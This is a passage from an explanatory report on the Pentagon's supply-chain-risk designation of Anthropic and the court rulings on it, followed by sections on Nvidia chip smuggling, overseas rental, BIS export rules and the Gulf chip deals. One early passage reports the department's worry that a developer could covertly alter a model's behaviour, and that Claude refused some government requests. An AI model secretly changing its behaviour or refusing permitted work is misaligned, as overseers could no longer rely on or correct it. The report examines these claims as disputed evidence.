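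The FASCSA designation was still in effect. A few days later Michael said Anthropic remained a supply-chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit agreed with him by two votes to one.

### The department's case

The department's best argument applies even if Anthropic means no harm. Elected officials and their appointees are responsible for decisions about war, and Congress and the courts can hold them to the law, while a company's directors answer to neither voters nor soldiers. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to "withhold, alter, or condition access" to critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. The institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the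 D.C. Circuit.

The department could also point out that Claude had refused requests from government staff. An Anthropic executive had also worried the department by asking a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei then said that Anthropic had no objection. Michael recalled a meeting in December 2025 at which Anthropic said the department would have to call the company for permission, in real time, if it wanted an exception to one of the two restrictions. A commander could reasonably object to making that call during an attack.

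The department also cannot tell what a model will do by reading its weights. It told the California court that Anthropic might "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to reflect the company's moral views. Any AI company could do that, but one that had publicly objected to certain uses had a clearer motive. The department tests each new model, but a model might behave differently in a situation that nobody thought to test.

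The department believed that letting Anthropic's own contract expire would not have been enough either, because other contractors had built Claude into products they sold to the department. An exclusion under FASCSA also covers Claude in those products.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argued that it was describing the limits of its product. Amodei told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Computers can combine lawfully obtained records about millions of people in a way that no team of analysts could, so "lawful" might permit a great deal. Anthropic's position resembles that of an aircraft engine supplier that warns against flying above a certain altitude, though the comparison fits the weapons argument better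 than the surveillance argument, which is partly a moral objection.

Anthropic also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not see, change or switch off Claude Gov once the department had it. In March, Michael had warned that Anthropic might shut off the model during an operation, but he dropped that claim a week later. The government's lawyers later told the court that live access was not the department's "true concern" and conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque.

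The department could more easily have bought from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. The restrictions had also been in force for two years without anyone in government recording a concern about the supply chain. Anthropic took this as a sign that the department's real objection was to the company's public criticism.

Anthropic had no technical means to enforce its clause, so the clause could not have halted an operation, and calling it a veto overstated its effect. But a demand for real-time calls does look like a claim to some part in operational decisions, even if it applied only to exceptions. The department's worries about refusals and hidden behaviour are good reasons to keep Claude away from weapons, but they don't explain Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings, which the government's lawyers admitted he had no statutory authority to impose.

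### Why the courts disagreed

The courts applied different laws to different actions. The California case covered the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation, while the D.C. Circuit considered only the FASCSA designation.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| Risk covered | An adversary may sabotage a system or "otherwise subvert" it | A person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
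| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the department acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Hearing before the designation | Necessary, because there was no emergency | Unnecessary, because the matter was urgent |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Much of the dispute depended on the difference between "subvert" and "manipulate". To "subvert" a system suggests hostile intent, and Judge Lin held that section 3252 concerns covert acts such as planting malicious code, not open disagreement about a contract. "Manipulate" can be neutral, and the appeals court read it as "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On that reading, a developer that trains a model to refuse certain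 tasks has manipulated it, whatever the developer's reasons.

The third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed. The words before "otherwise manipulate" in FASCSA include sabotage and maliciously introducing unwanted functions, and she thought the law as a whole required malice. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the hearing in May she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach". The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) notes that the majority did not dispute Judge Lin's reading of section 3252 or her finding that Anthropic had no bad motive. Both rulings could therefore be right on the statutes alone.

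The two courts also differed over how far to defer to the department. Judge Lin examined whether the department's explanation matched its conduct, and thought it did not, given the email of 4 March and the government's continuing interest in Mythos. She also found that the wrong official had prepared the risk assessment and nobody had seriously considered milder measures. The appeals court asked only whether the department's conclusion was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the department's favour. It found "ample support" for the conclusion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, and said weighing the competing risks was a task for the president and the secretary.

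The courts disagreed about free speech, which the different statutes don't explain. Judge Lin relied on the timing, the insults in the two announcements, and Michael's memorandum, which said the risk grew when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's speech was protected but found that it had not caused the designation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) treats the two findings as inconsistent.

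The restrictions were already old by early 2026, so something else must have changed then. It may have been the publicity, as Judge Lin thought, or Hegseth's order of 9 January, which made a restriction the department had tolerated a breach of its policy. The order would explain why the department wanted a new contract, but not why it complained about the press in its memorandum.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer also thinks the appeals court's reading of FASCSA has no obvious limit. If being able to restrict a product is enough to make its supplier a supply-chain risk, a cloud company that threatens to suspend service over an unpaid bill might be one too. The ruling would then deter suppliers from including many contract terms unrelated to AI safety.

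### The dispute since September

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had applied a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" to every government contractor (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

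The FASCSA designation remains in force. Some military contractors may have to find out where their work relies on Claude, report this, and stop using Claude if the department tells them to. It is less clear whether they can use Claude for tasks such as payroll.

Michael repeated on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. That is a much longer list than the two restrictions at issue in court. He may have been thinking of Anthropic's stricter commercial terms, which contractors would normally accept when they use Claude for their own work. When asked whether the department still used Claude, he said it did not for "war activities", which does not exclude other uses.

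### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had asked about the designation. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration that was unrelated to defence.

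These are the company's own figures, and the injunction prevented some of the damage. The publicity also brought in customers. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* describes a surge in public use of Claude alongside the caution among contractors. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic's shares closed 17 per cent above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading, although they fell back the next morning. A developer with a large civilian business could evidently survive this kind of retaliation, but a smaller one that sold mainly to the military might not, and it would probably have accepted the clause.

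### The terms that rivals accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. It said that the department could use its models for all lawful purposes, but that the agreement excluded mass domestic surveillance and using them to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would keep the models in the cloud and run its own safeguards on them.

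These limits resemble the ones Anthropic wanted, but a ban that applies only where law or policy requires human control permits all other uses that are lawful and within policy, and the department writes much of the policy. OpenAI relied more on its technical safeguards. If they work as described, OpenAI has more practical control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov, which had stricter written restrictions, but Anthropic could not see whether anyone obeyed them.

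In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" and said that much of what OpenAI and the department had said about it was untrue. He wrote this on the day he lost a customer to OpenAI, so his opinion is not strong evidence. But outsiders can't easily show that he was wrong, because the safeguards run on classified work.

Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the department had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on its classified systems. Hegseth's January order required the "any lawful use" clause in all such contracts, so these companies presumably accepted it. There is little public information about whether any of them negotiated side terms, as OpenAI says it did.

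The department accepted safeguards run by OpenAI after treating Anthropic's restrictions as a threat. This is odd because a safeguard that can block a request interferes with an operation more directly than a contract clause does. The department may have cared most about who has the final say under the contract, trusted OpenAI more, or wanted a quick replacement.

### Whether the department now takes more risk

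Anthropic's two restrictions could make the department more careful only if the department had no good alternative to Claude. In the earlier notation, the department would accept the restrictions only while they reduced Claude's value to it by less than *v* − *w*, Claude's advantage over the next best model. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers implies that he thought this advantage was small.

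His department behaved as though it were larger, at least for a while. It gave itself six months to replace Claude, and it used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. The government was also unwilling to give up Mythos. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on the model in April, and news reports at the time said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment". It seems the government could replace Claude for general use but could not, that spring, replace Mythos, Anthropic's best model for finding security flaws.

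Once several rivals could serve the same systems, Anthropic's refusal mostly determined which company's model the department would use. The department could now use another company's model for purposes that Anthropic forbade, unless that company's terms or safeguards prevented it. If every leading developer had kept the same two restrictions, the department would have had to accept them, use weaker models, or try to compel supply. Similarly, in Gan's model of competing laboratories, restraint by one laboratory achieves much less than restraint by all.

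Replacing Claude could still have lowered the risk if it was less reliable than its rivals for military work or more likely to refuse an urgent request, and raised the risk if it was more reliable. The department also lost a supplier that was willing to tell it where its model might fail, and other suppliers may now be less willing to do the same. In a brief to the California court, 38 people who work at major AI companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about the risks, but nobody has measured whether they did.

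It is also not publicly known whether the department has used, or plans to use, any company's model for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. If it never intended either, the two restrictions prevented nothing, and removing them has so far changed only who decides whether such uses are allowed. Even if officials say in good faith that they intend neither, their successors might change course, which is one reason to want the limits in a contract.

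It is equally hard to tell whether the restrictions affected military users while in force. Nobody has produced evidence of a breach, but Anthropic could not see the prompts. The monitoring software on Claude Gov gave the prompts risk scores. If the department kept those scores, it could check whether its staff ever tried to use Claude for either restricted purpose, and compare the scores with whatever its new suppliers record.

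## Smuggling and overseas rental under US chip controls

The Pentagon could replace Claude with another American company's model, but Chinese AI developers have no equally good substitute for Nvidia's best chips, which US rules bar from China. Huawei makes AI chips there, but training a model on them can take more time and engineering, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). Chinese companies have therefore kept using Nvidia's chips by obtaining ones smuggled into China, buying them through subsidiaries abroad, and renting time on them in foreign data centres.

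Smuggling chips is evasion because it breaks the export rules. Renting them overseas was mostly lawful avoidance until the US government tightened the rules in November 2026. BIS, the US export-control agency, says purchases by subsidiaries needed a licence all along, though exporters had some reason to doubt this for about a year.

### Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips, so researchers estimate the number from indictments, news reports, trade records and advertisements. In *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist's estimate that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024. They based this partly on 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Where sellers stated their stock, it averaged about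 1,200 chips for server listings and 400 for single-card listings. This implied a total of around 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, though CNAS (2025) describes the data as patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and more than one can advertise the same chips.

Later estimates use H100-equivalents, which count each chip by its speed relative to an H100. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found evidence in indictments and investigative reporting that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch AI's median estimate of the true total was 660,000, which would be about a third of all China's compute. The low end of its range, 290,000, is roughly what the direct evidence supports.

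ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses Grunewald and Fist's median estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and runs a similar simulation for 2025. The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. It believes that restricted Nvidia hardware drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*.

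| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | Median of 312,000 H100-equivalents |
| Epoch AI | Up to the end of 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, median 660,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, converted by Tom's Hardware | Recent years | 1.5 to 2.1 million chips |

ChinaTalk's medians for the two years add up to about 450,000, well within Epoch AI's range. This is weak confirmation, because the estimates draw on much of the same reporting. Tom's Hardware calculated the number of chips, which SemiAnalysis did not publish, by dividing 1.5 gigawatts by the rated power of a single chip (700 watts for an H200 or 1,000 for the newer B200). The number would be lower if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers cooling and the rest of each server.

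Trade records provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Differences in how countries record goods that pass through a third country can also produce such gaps, but this one is large.

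Chinese government records show a much smaller flow. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The count covers only purchases that appear in those records.

In March 2026, the United States charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people. According to Tom's Hardware's account of the indictment, they sold about $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, and $510 million of this equipment was then diverted to China. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants deceived auditors about where the servers were. In Taiwan, the authorities have accused nine people of arranging illegal exports of 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300 chips. They allege that 74 of the servers reached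 China, which would amount to about 2,000 H100-equivalents if each held eight chips.

Even the American case, by far the larger of the two, involves only a small part of the smuggling that Epoch AI estimates. It also suggests that investigators should be careful with sales figures, because a buyer in South-East Asia may divert some of its servers and use the rest as it said it would. In this case, prosecutors allege that about a fifth were diverted.

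### Purchases through subsidiaries

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to sell advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, including their subsidiaries in places such as Singapore. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule also changed these provisions, so when BIS declined to enforce that rule, exporters were unsure whether the 2023 requirement still applied outside China. On 31 May 2026, BIS confirmed that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A BIS spokesperson described the requirements as "in place since 2023" (Tolomia, 2026).

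There seems to be no public estimate of how many chips these subsidiaries bought. Counting them would also be difficult, because a subsidiary in Malaysia usually buys chips for engineers elsewhere to use remotely. A researcher who added the chips that subsidiaries own to the chips that Chinese companies use abroad could easily count some twice.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could still rent one. The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that Nvidia's chips could sit in Malaysia "in full compliance while a customer in Shenzhen logs in" (The Korea Times). BIS had advised that its rules did not cover the sale of computing capacity. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) notes that demand for chips in neighbouring countries rose as sales to China fell, and suggests that there was little reason to smuggle chips when renting them out appeared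 to be legal.

The scale of this rental is even less certain than that of smuggling. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies can use about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 of these are legally bought foreign chips. Subtracting those and the 450,000 smuggled ones leaves roughly 1.9 million, which covers both Chinese-made chips and capacity rented abroad. ChinaTalk says the lack of information about remote access is one of the two main reasons its total is so uncertain, and it has called for cloud companies to identify their customers.

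Other figures show only that the market is large enough to support a lot of rental. About 275,000 Nvidia AI chips entered Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI data cited in Fernholz's *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models*. Ryan Fedasiuk, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Hindustan Times that Singapore accounted for nearly 20 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, although no major AI laboratory has its headquarters there. Neither figure separates Chinese renters from others, and a company can pay for chips in Singapore but install them elsewhere.

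Finished models also contain some evidence. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the weights of open models from Chinese developers and found signs that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4, were trained on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to Chinese companies. But as Fernholz points out, these signs cannot show where the chips were. A model trained in a rented Malaysian data centre would look the same as one trained on smuggled chips in Shanghai. The White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

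BIS now says that some of this rental was unlawful. The 2023 rule required a licence for chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. In November 2026, BIS stated that this had always included chips for a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the centre's computing power. Holland & Knight notes that BIS wants companies to report themselves if they broke the rule by reading it more narrowly. National Law Review treats BIS's statement as a retroactive ban.

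An exporter that relied on BIS's earlier advice may therefore face a penalty for sales it believed were legal. That could make exporters more cautious about using gaps in future rules. It could also convince them that following BIS's advice offers little protection, which would give them less reason to ask for it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, rents out computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia. It began in 2023 as an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business and became the largest buyer of Nvidia's chips in the region. HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions* cites a Bloomberg report that Megaspeed and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025.

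US authorities suspect that some of these chips went to China. Khaleej Times' *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports following Nvidia scandal* (2026) gives the timeline from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia in May 2025 for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, and federal agents inspected Megaspeed's premises in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

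On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to its Entity List. American exporters, and anyone else who handles goods under US export control, now need a licence to supply these companies, and BIS will normally refuse one (Qazinform, *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed*, 2026).

Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). No breach has been publicly established. The two departments promised to act on "any criminal conduct that may have occurred". The listing cites a risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, and the department can act on that risk without proving that any chips reached them.

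Most or all of the $4.6 billion of hardware could be in the data centres where Megaspeed said it would be, serving Chinese customers in a way that most lawyers then thought legal. The figure is therefore not an estimate of smuggling. A company that rents chips to Chinese customers and one that plans to smuggle them would place similar orders with Nvidia, so an inspector has to check repeatedly that the chips are still in the data centres to tell the two apart.

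The investigation opened by December 2024, at least 22 months before the blacklisting. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have waited to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. A company that expects diplomacy to delay its punishment has less to fear from detection, so better inspections would not deter it much.

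Experts also disagree about what the listing does. Chris McGuire, who worked on export controls in the Biden administration, said it would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia's chips. Factories in Taiwan make most of those chips, and the department had left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. If so, the listing still matters for those chips, because BIS presumes it will refuse a licence.

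### The November 2026 rule

BIS released its interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, a week before it listed Megaspeed, and the rule took effect on 19 November. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a foreign data centre gives, or will give, companies from China and other restricted countries more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP).

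A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so:

- TPP of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 = 15,832
- chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A data centre can rent at most 757 H100s to Chinese companies without crossing the threshold. Because the threshold is fixed, the number of chips it allows falls as chips get faster. National Law Review calculates the equivalent chip counts.

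| Nvidia chip | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 |

When a supplier applies the threshold, the rule treats "linked data centers" as one. A digital connection is enough to link them, so an operator that runs one customer's job across buildings in two countries has to count those buildings together.

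The supplier then has to work out whose use counts. The rule covers computing power provided "to or for" a Chinese company. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) and Holland & Knight, this includes chips used by a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. A Spanish start-up that rents 1,000 H100s to build a model for a client in Beijing could therefore trigger the requirement, even with no Chinese owner.

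BIS next expects the supplier to ask how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them, directly or indirectly. The test covers control as well as ownership so that companies cannot escape it by restructuring. If the data centre refuses to answer or cannot, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, and the supplier can go ahead only if it resolves the doubt or gets a licence. Under ordinary rules a supplier might have preferred not to ask so that it could say it did not know, but the presumption removes that advantage.

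The supplier also has to warn the data centre that a later change of use may need permission. Centres that already provided a "significant volume" of computing power to Chinese companies have until about 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS did not define "significant volume", though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP qualifies. BIS will decide each application individually.

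The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as those used by online shops, if the supplier reports the arrangement. The exemption does not cover anything that generates text, images or software. The rule also does not apply to data centres in the United States, because a chip that stays in the country has not been exported, so a Chinese company can still rent chips in Virginia without triggering this rule.

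Exporters also need a licence, based on destination rather than end user, to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS considers to have a higher risk of diversion. BIS can add countries to this list. When it reviews an application, it will consider how well the country enforces export controls and works with American investigators. Recipients with US headquarters or a US parent are exempt, but their suppliers must report to BIS each month what they shipped, how much, and to whom. Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia without the licence a Malaysian competitor would need.

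### Detection, cost and alternatives

The rule should make large rentals easier to detect. Before November, a data centre in Johor could rent thousands of chips to a Chinese company without anyone having to report it to the US government. Now the chip supplier has to ask about such rentals, and investigators can demand records of the answers. The monthly reports also list where US companies' chips are supposed to be in the five countries, and BIS can check them against what its inspectors find.

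These records are reliable only if data centres and their customers tell the truth. A tenant that hides its Chinese owner behind other companies may pass the checks. The records will do even less to stop smuggling, since the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly deceived auditors who inspected the equipment. Fedasiuk, who supports the rule, says its effect will depend on enforcement.

He expects compliance to cost operators little, because they should already know who their customers are. Lawyers at Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expect more difficulty in *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026), because suppliers and operators may have to find out about their customers' customers, and existing contracts may not give them the right to ask. Each view is plausible for some operators. Checking the owners of ten large tenants is cheap, but checking thousands of small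 ones that resell capacity or build models for others is expensive. An operator that depends on Chinese tenants could also lose most of its income, which would cost it far more than the checks.

For Chinese developers, the rule takes away one of the best alternatives to buying chips. They still have several others:

- They can rent up to the threshold from a foreign data centre, or rent chips in the United States.
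- They can use Chinese chips. Huawei says that its next generation will be ready in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned.
- They can buy the less powerful H200, for which BIS has considered individual licence applications since January 2026, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced. But US conditions have held up shipments, and Beijing is reportedly reluctant to allow purchases.
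- They can turn to smugglers, or to operators willing to hide them.

If legal rental had been meeting demand that smugglers would otherwise have met, restricting it will make smuggling more profitable. Honest operators will turn Chinese tenants away or apply for licences, so those willing to break the rule will be able to charge more. The number of violations may also rise without any change in behaviour, since some rentals that were legal in October are now breaches. Researchers comparing smuggling or evasion before and after the rule will need to separate these effects. By early December 2026 it was too soon to see any of them.

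### Whether the work moved to places with less safety oversight

Nobody appears to have measured whether smuggling and rental moved AI development to places with less safety oversight. The estimates above cover only chips, dollars and gigawatts, not what developers did with the chips, whether they tested their models for dangerous abilities, or whether anyone supervised their work.

Renting chips abroad may have made little difference to the risks Chinese developers take. A developer that trains a model in Malaysia still employs the same engineers and answers to the same government, and the US rules never required a safety test in China or Malaysia. Smuggling could matter more. The operator of a rented data centre can observe some of what its tenants do and can end their leases, so the United States could in principle have required operators to check for safety as well as nationality. It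 has no such influence over smuggled chips in China or chips that Huawei makes there. If the November rule pushes developers from rented chips to either of these, the United States will lose a possible way to influence how they work, though one it has never used for safety.

Secrecy might also make developers less careful. A company that cannot admit which chips it used has a reason to publish less about how it trained its model, which would make the model harder for outside researchers to assess. But a developer can hide its hardware and still test its model thoroughly.

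Researchers could use DePue's method to study this by comparing the safety testing that Chinese developers report for models with and without signs of restricted chips. Fedasiuk says DePue found signs of advanced chips in nearly every leading Chinese model, so a comparison group would be hard to find. The few models without these signs probably come from smaller developers, which may test less simply because they have less money.

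## How governments and buyers reacted to conditions on US chips

Since January 2025, governments and chip makers have reacted very differently to three American policies on chip exports. Allies and chip makers objected to the AI Diffusion Rule, and the United States dropped it before anyone had to comply. The United Arab Emirates agreed to invest heavily in the United States in return for chips. China's government discouraged Chinese companies from buying chips that the United States was willing to sell them.

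### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration released its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. The rule divided countries into three groups.

| Group | Examples | Terms for the most advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | Britain, Germany, Japan, Taiwan | No national cap |
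| Most other countries | Poland, Switzerland, India, Singapore, the UAE | A cap of about 50,000 H100s per country |
| Countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | China, Russia, Iran | Licences normally refused |

The cap for the middle group was 790 million units of total processing performance for the years 2025 to 2027, or about 49,900 H100s. Small orders, up to roughly 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards it. Buyers who wanted more than the cap could get it by accepting further conditions:

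- A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.
- A company from the middle group could apply for trusted status, which would let it install the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s in one country by the end of 2027. In return it had to meet US cybersecurity standards, guard its buildings, vet its staff and report to BIS.
- An American cloud company with trusted status could build abroad without using up any country's cap. It had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7 per cent in any one country in the middle group.

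Nvidia criticized the rule on the day of its release, arguing that it covered ordinary technology and would drive customers to foreign suppliers. The European Commission also objected, saying that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The rule put ten EU members in the top group and the other 17, including Poland and Portugal, in the middle one, although goods move freely among all 27.

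Few of those 17 countries were likely to need 50,000 H100s soon, so the cap would have caused most of them little immediate hardship, though it might have mattered later. In February 2025 the Commission announced plans for AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and one in Poland would have needed twice the country's basic allocation. Still, the Commission seems to have objected mainly to unequal treatment, since members of the single market, most of them also NATO allies, would have faced different terms for the same chips. Nvidia had a commercial reason to complain, because the caps would have limited its sales.

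BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says the announcement came "amid protests from industry and U.S. partners and allies". BIS said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

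Neither the backlash nor the change of president fully explains why the rule was dropped. Nvidia and the Commission objected in January, but the Biden administration did not withdraw it, so protest alone was not enough, at least in the short time before Biden left office. New presidents often discard their predecessors' policies, but the Trump administration left the rule in place for almost four months. It was also willing to restrict chips, as it showed by halting some sales to China in April 2025 and by issuing the November 2026 rule on data centres.

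Trump's foreign policy also helps explain the repeal. He arrived in Saudi Arabia on the day BIS announced it, beginning a tour of the Gulf in which he offered chips as part of much larger deals. Fixed national caps would have limited what he could offer. The change of administration probably made repeal possible, while the protests and the Gulf deals gave the new administration reasons to go through with it.

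The rule remained in the regulations for another 18 months, during which, Morrison Foerster notes, companies were unsure which parts still reflected BIS's policy. In November 2026, BIS formally rescinded most of it and, according to Holland & Knight, replaced the worldwide licence requirement with narrower ones. Of the countries that had faced a cap, Poland and Portugal no longer need a licence simply because of where they are, but Singapore and Malaysia do.

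Because BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, nobody knows how many governments would have signed agreements to double their caps, or how many companies would have accepted the security standards. The protests show only how some governments and companies reacted to a burden they expected.

### The Gulf agreements

Two days after BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule, Trump announced plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus that would eventually draw five gigawatts of power. The UAE promised to bring its security rules closer to America's, to prevent the diversion of chips, and to invest in, build or finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. Tom's Hardware later described the investment term as a dollar invested in the United States for every dollar invested at home. The security terms of the chip approvals that followed in November remain secret, so outsiders cannot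 judge how intrusive they are.

The investment term costs a rich country much less than a poor one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a government spends $10 billion on data centres at home and must spend another $10 billion on data centres in America, which return 6 per cent a year. If the government already has the money and could have earned 8 per cent elsewhere, the condition costs it $200 million a year. If it has to borrow the second $10 billion at 12 per cent to earn the same 6 per cent, it loses $600 million a year, and it may not find a lender at all.

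The UAE might also have made some of these investments without the condition. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026). Core42, G42's cloud division, is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. An investor can meet a matching requirement with money it already planned to spend in the US.

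The UAE had few other places to get comparable chips. EnterpriseAM reports that no rival yet matches Nvidia's Blackwell chips for training, and that chips from AMD and Qualcomm need the same American approval. G42 had also promised to stop buying Chinese equipment. Access to US chips was worth far more to the UAE than the alternative, and Abu Dhabi could afford the cost of complying, which was mostly financial.

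American data centres became more useful to their Emirati owners after the war with Iran began, because a company with capacity in New York, for example, could keep a copy of its data somewhere safer. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the UAE, and Amazon said in September that it could not restore data held in only one of its zones there.

In July 2026 the United States rewarded the UAE with licence-free access for G42, Core42 and other approved recipients. It also moved the country into Country Group A:5, a category for its closest export-control partners, and said it intended to "favorably review" applications from MGX. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department cited decades of cooperation against Iran and its allies, the UAE's help during that year's strikes on Iran, and Emirati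 investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion. EnterpriseAM describes a $1.4 trillion pledge, which is not the same as money already invested.

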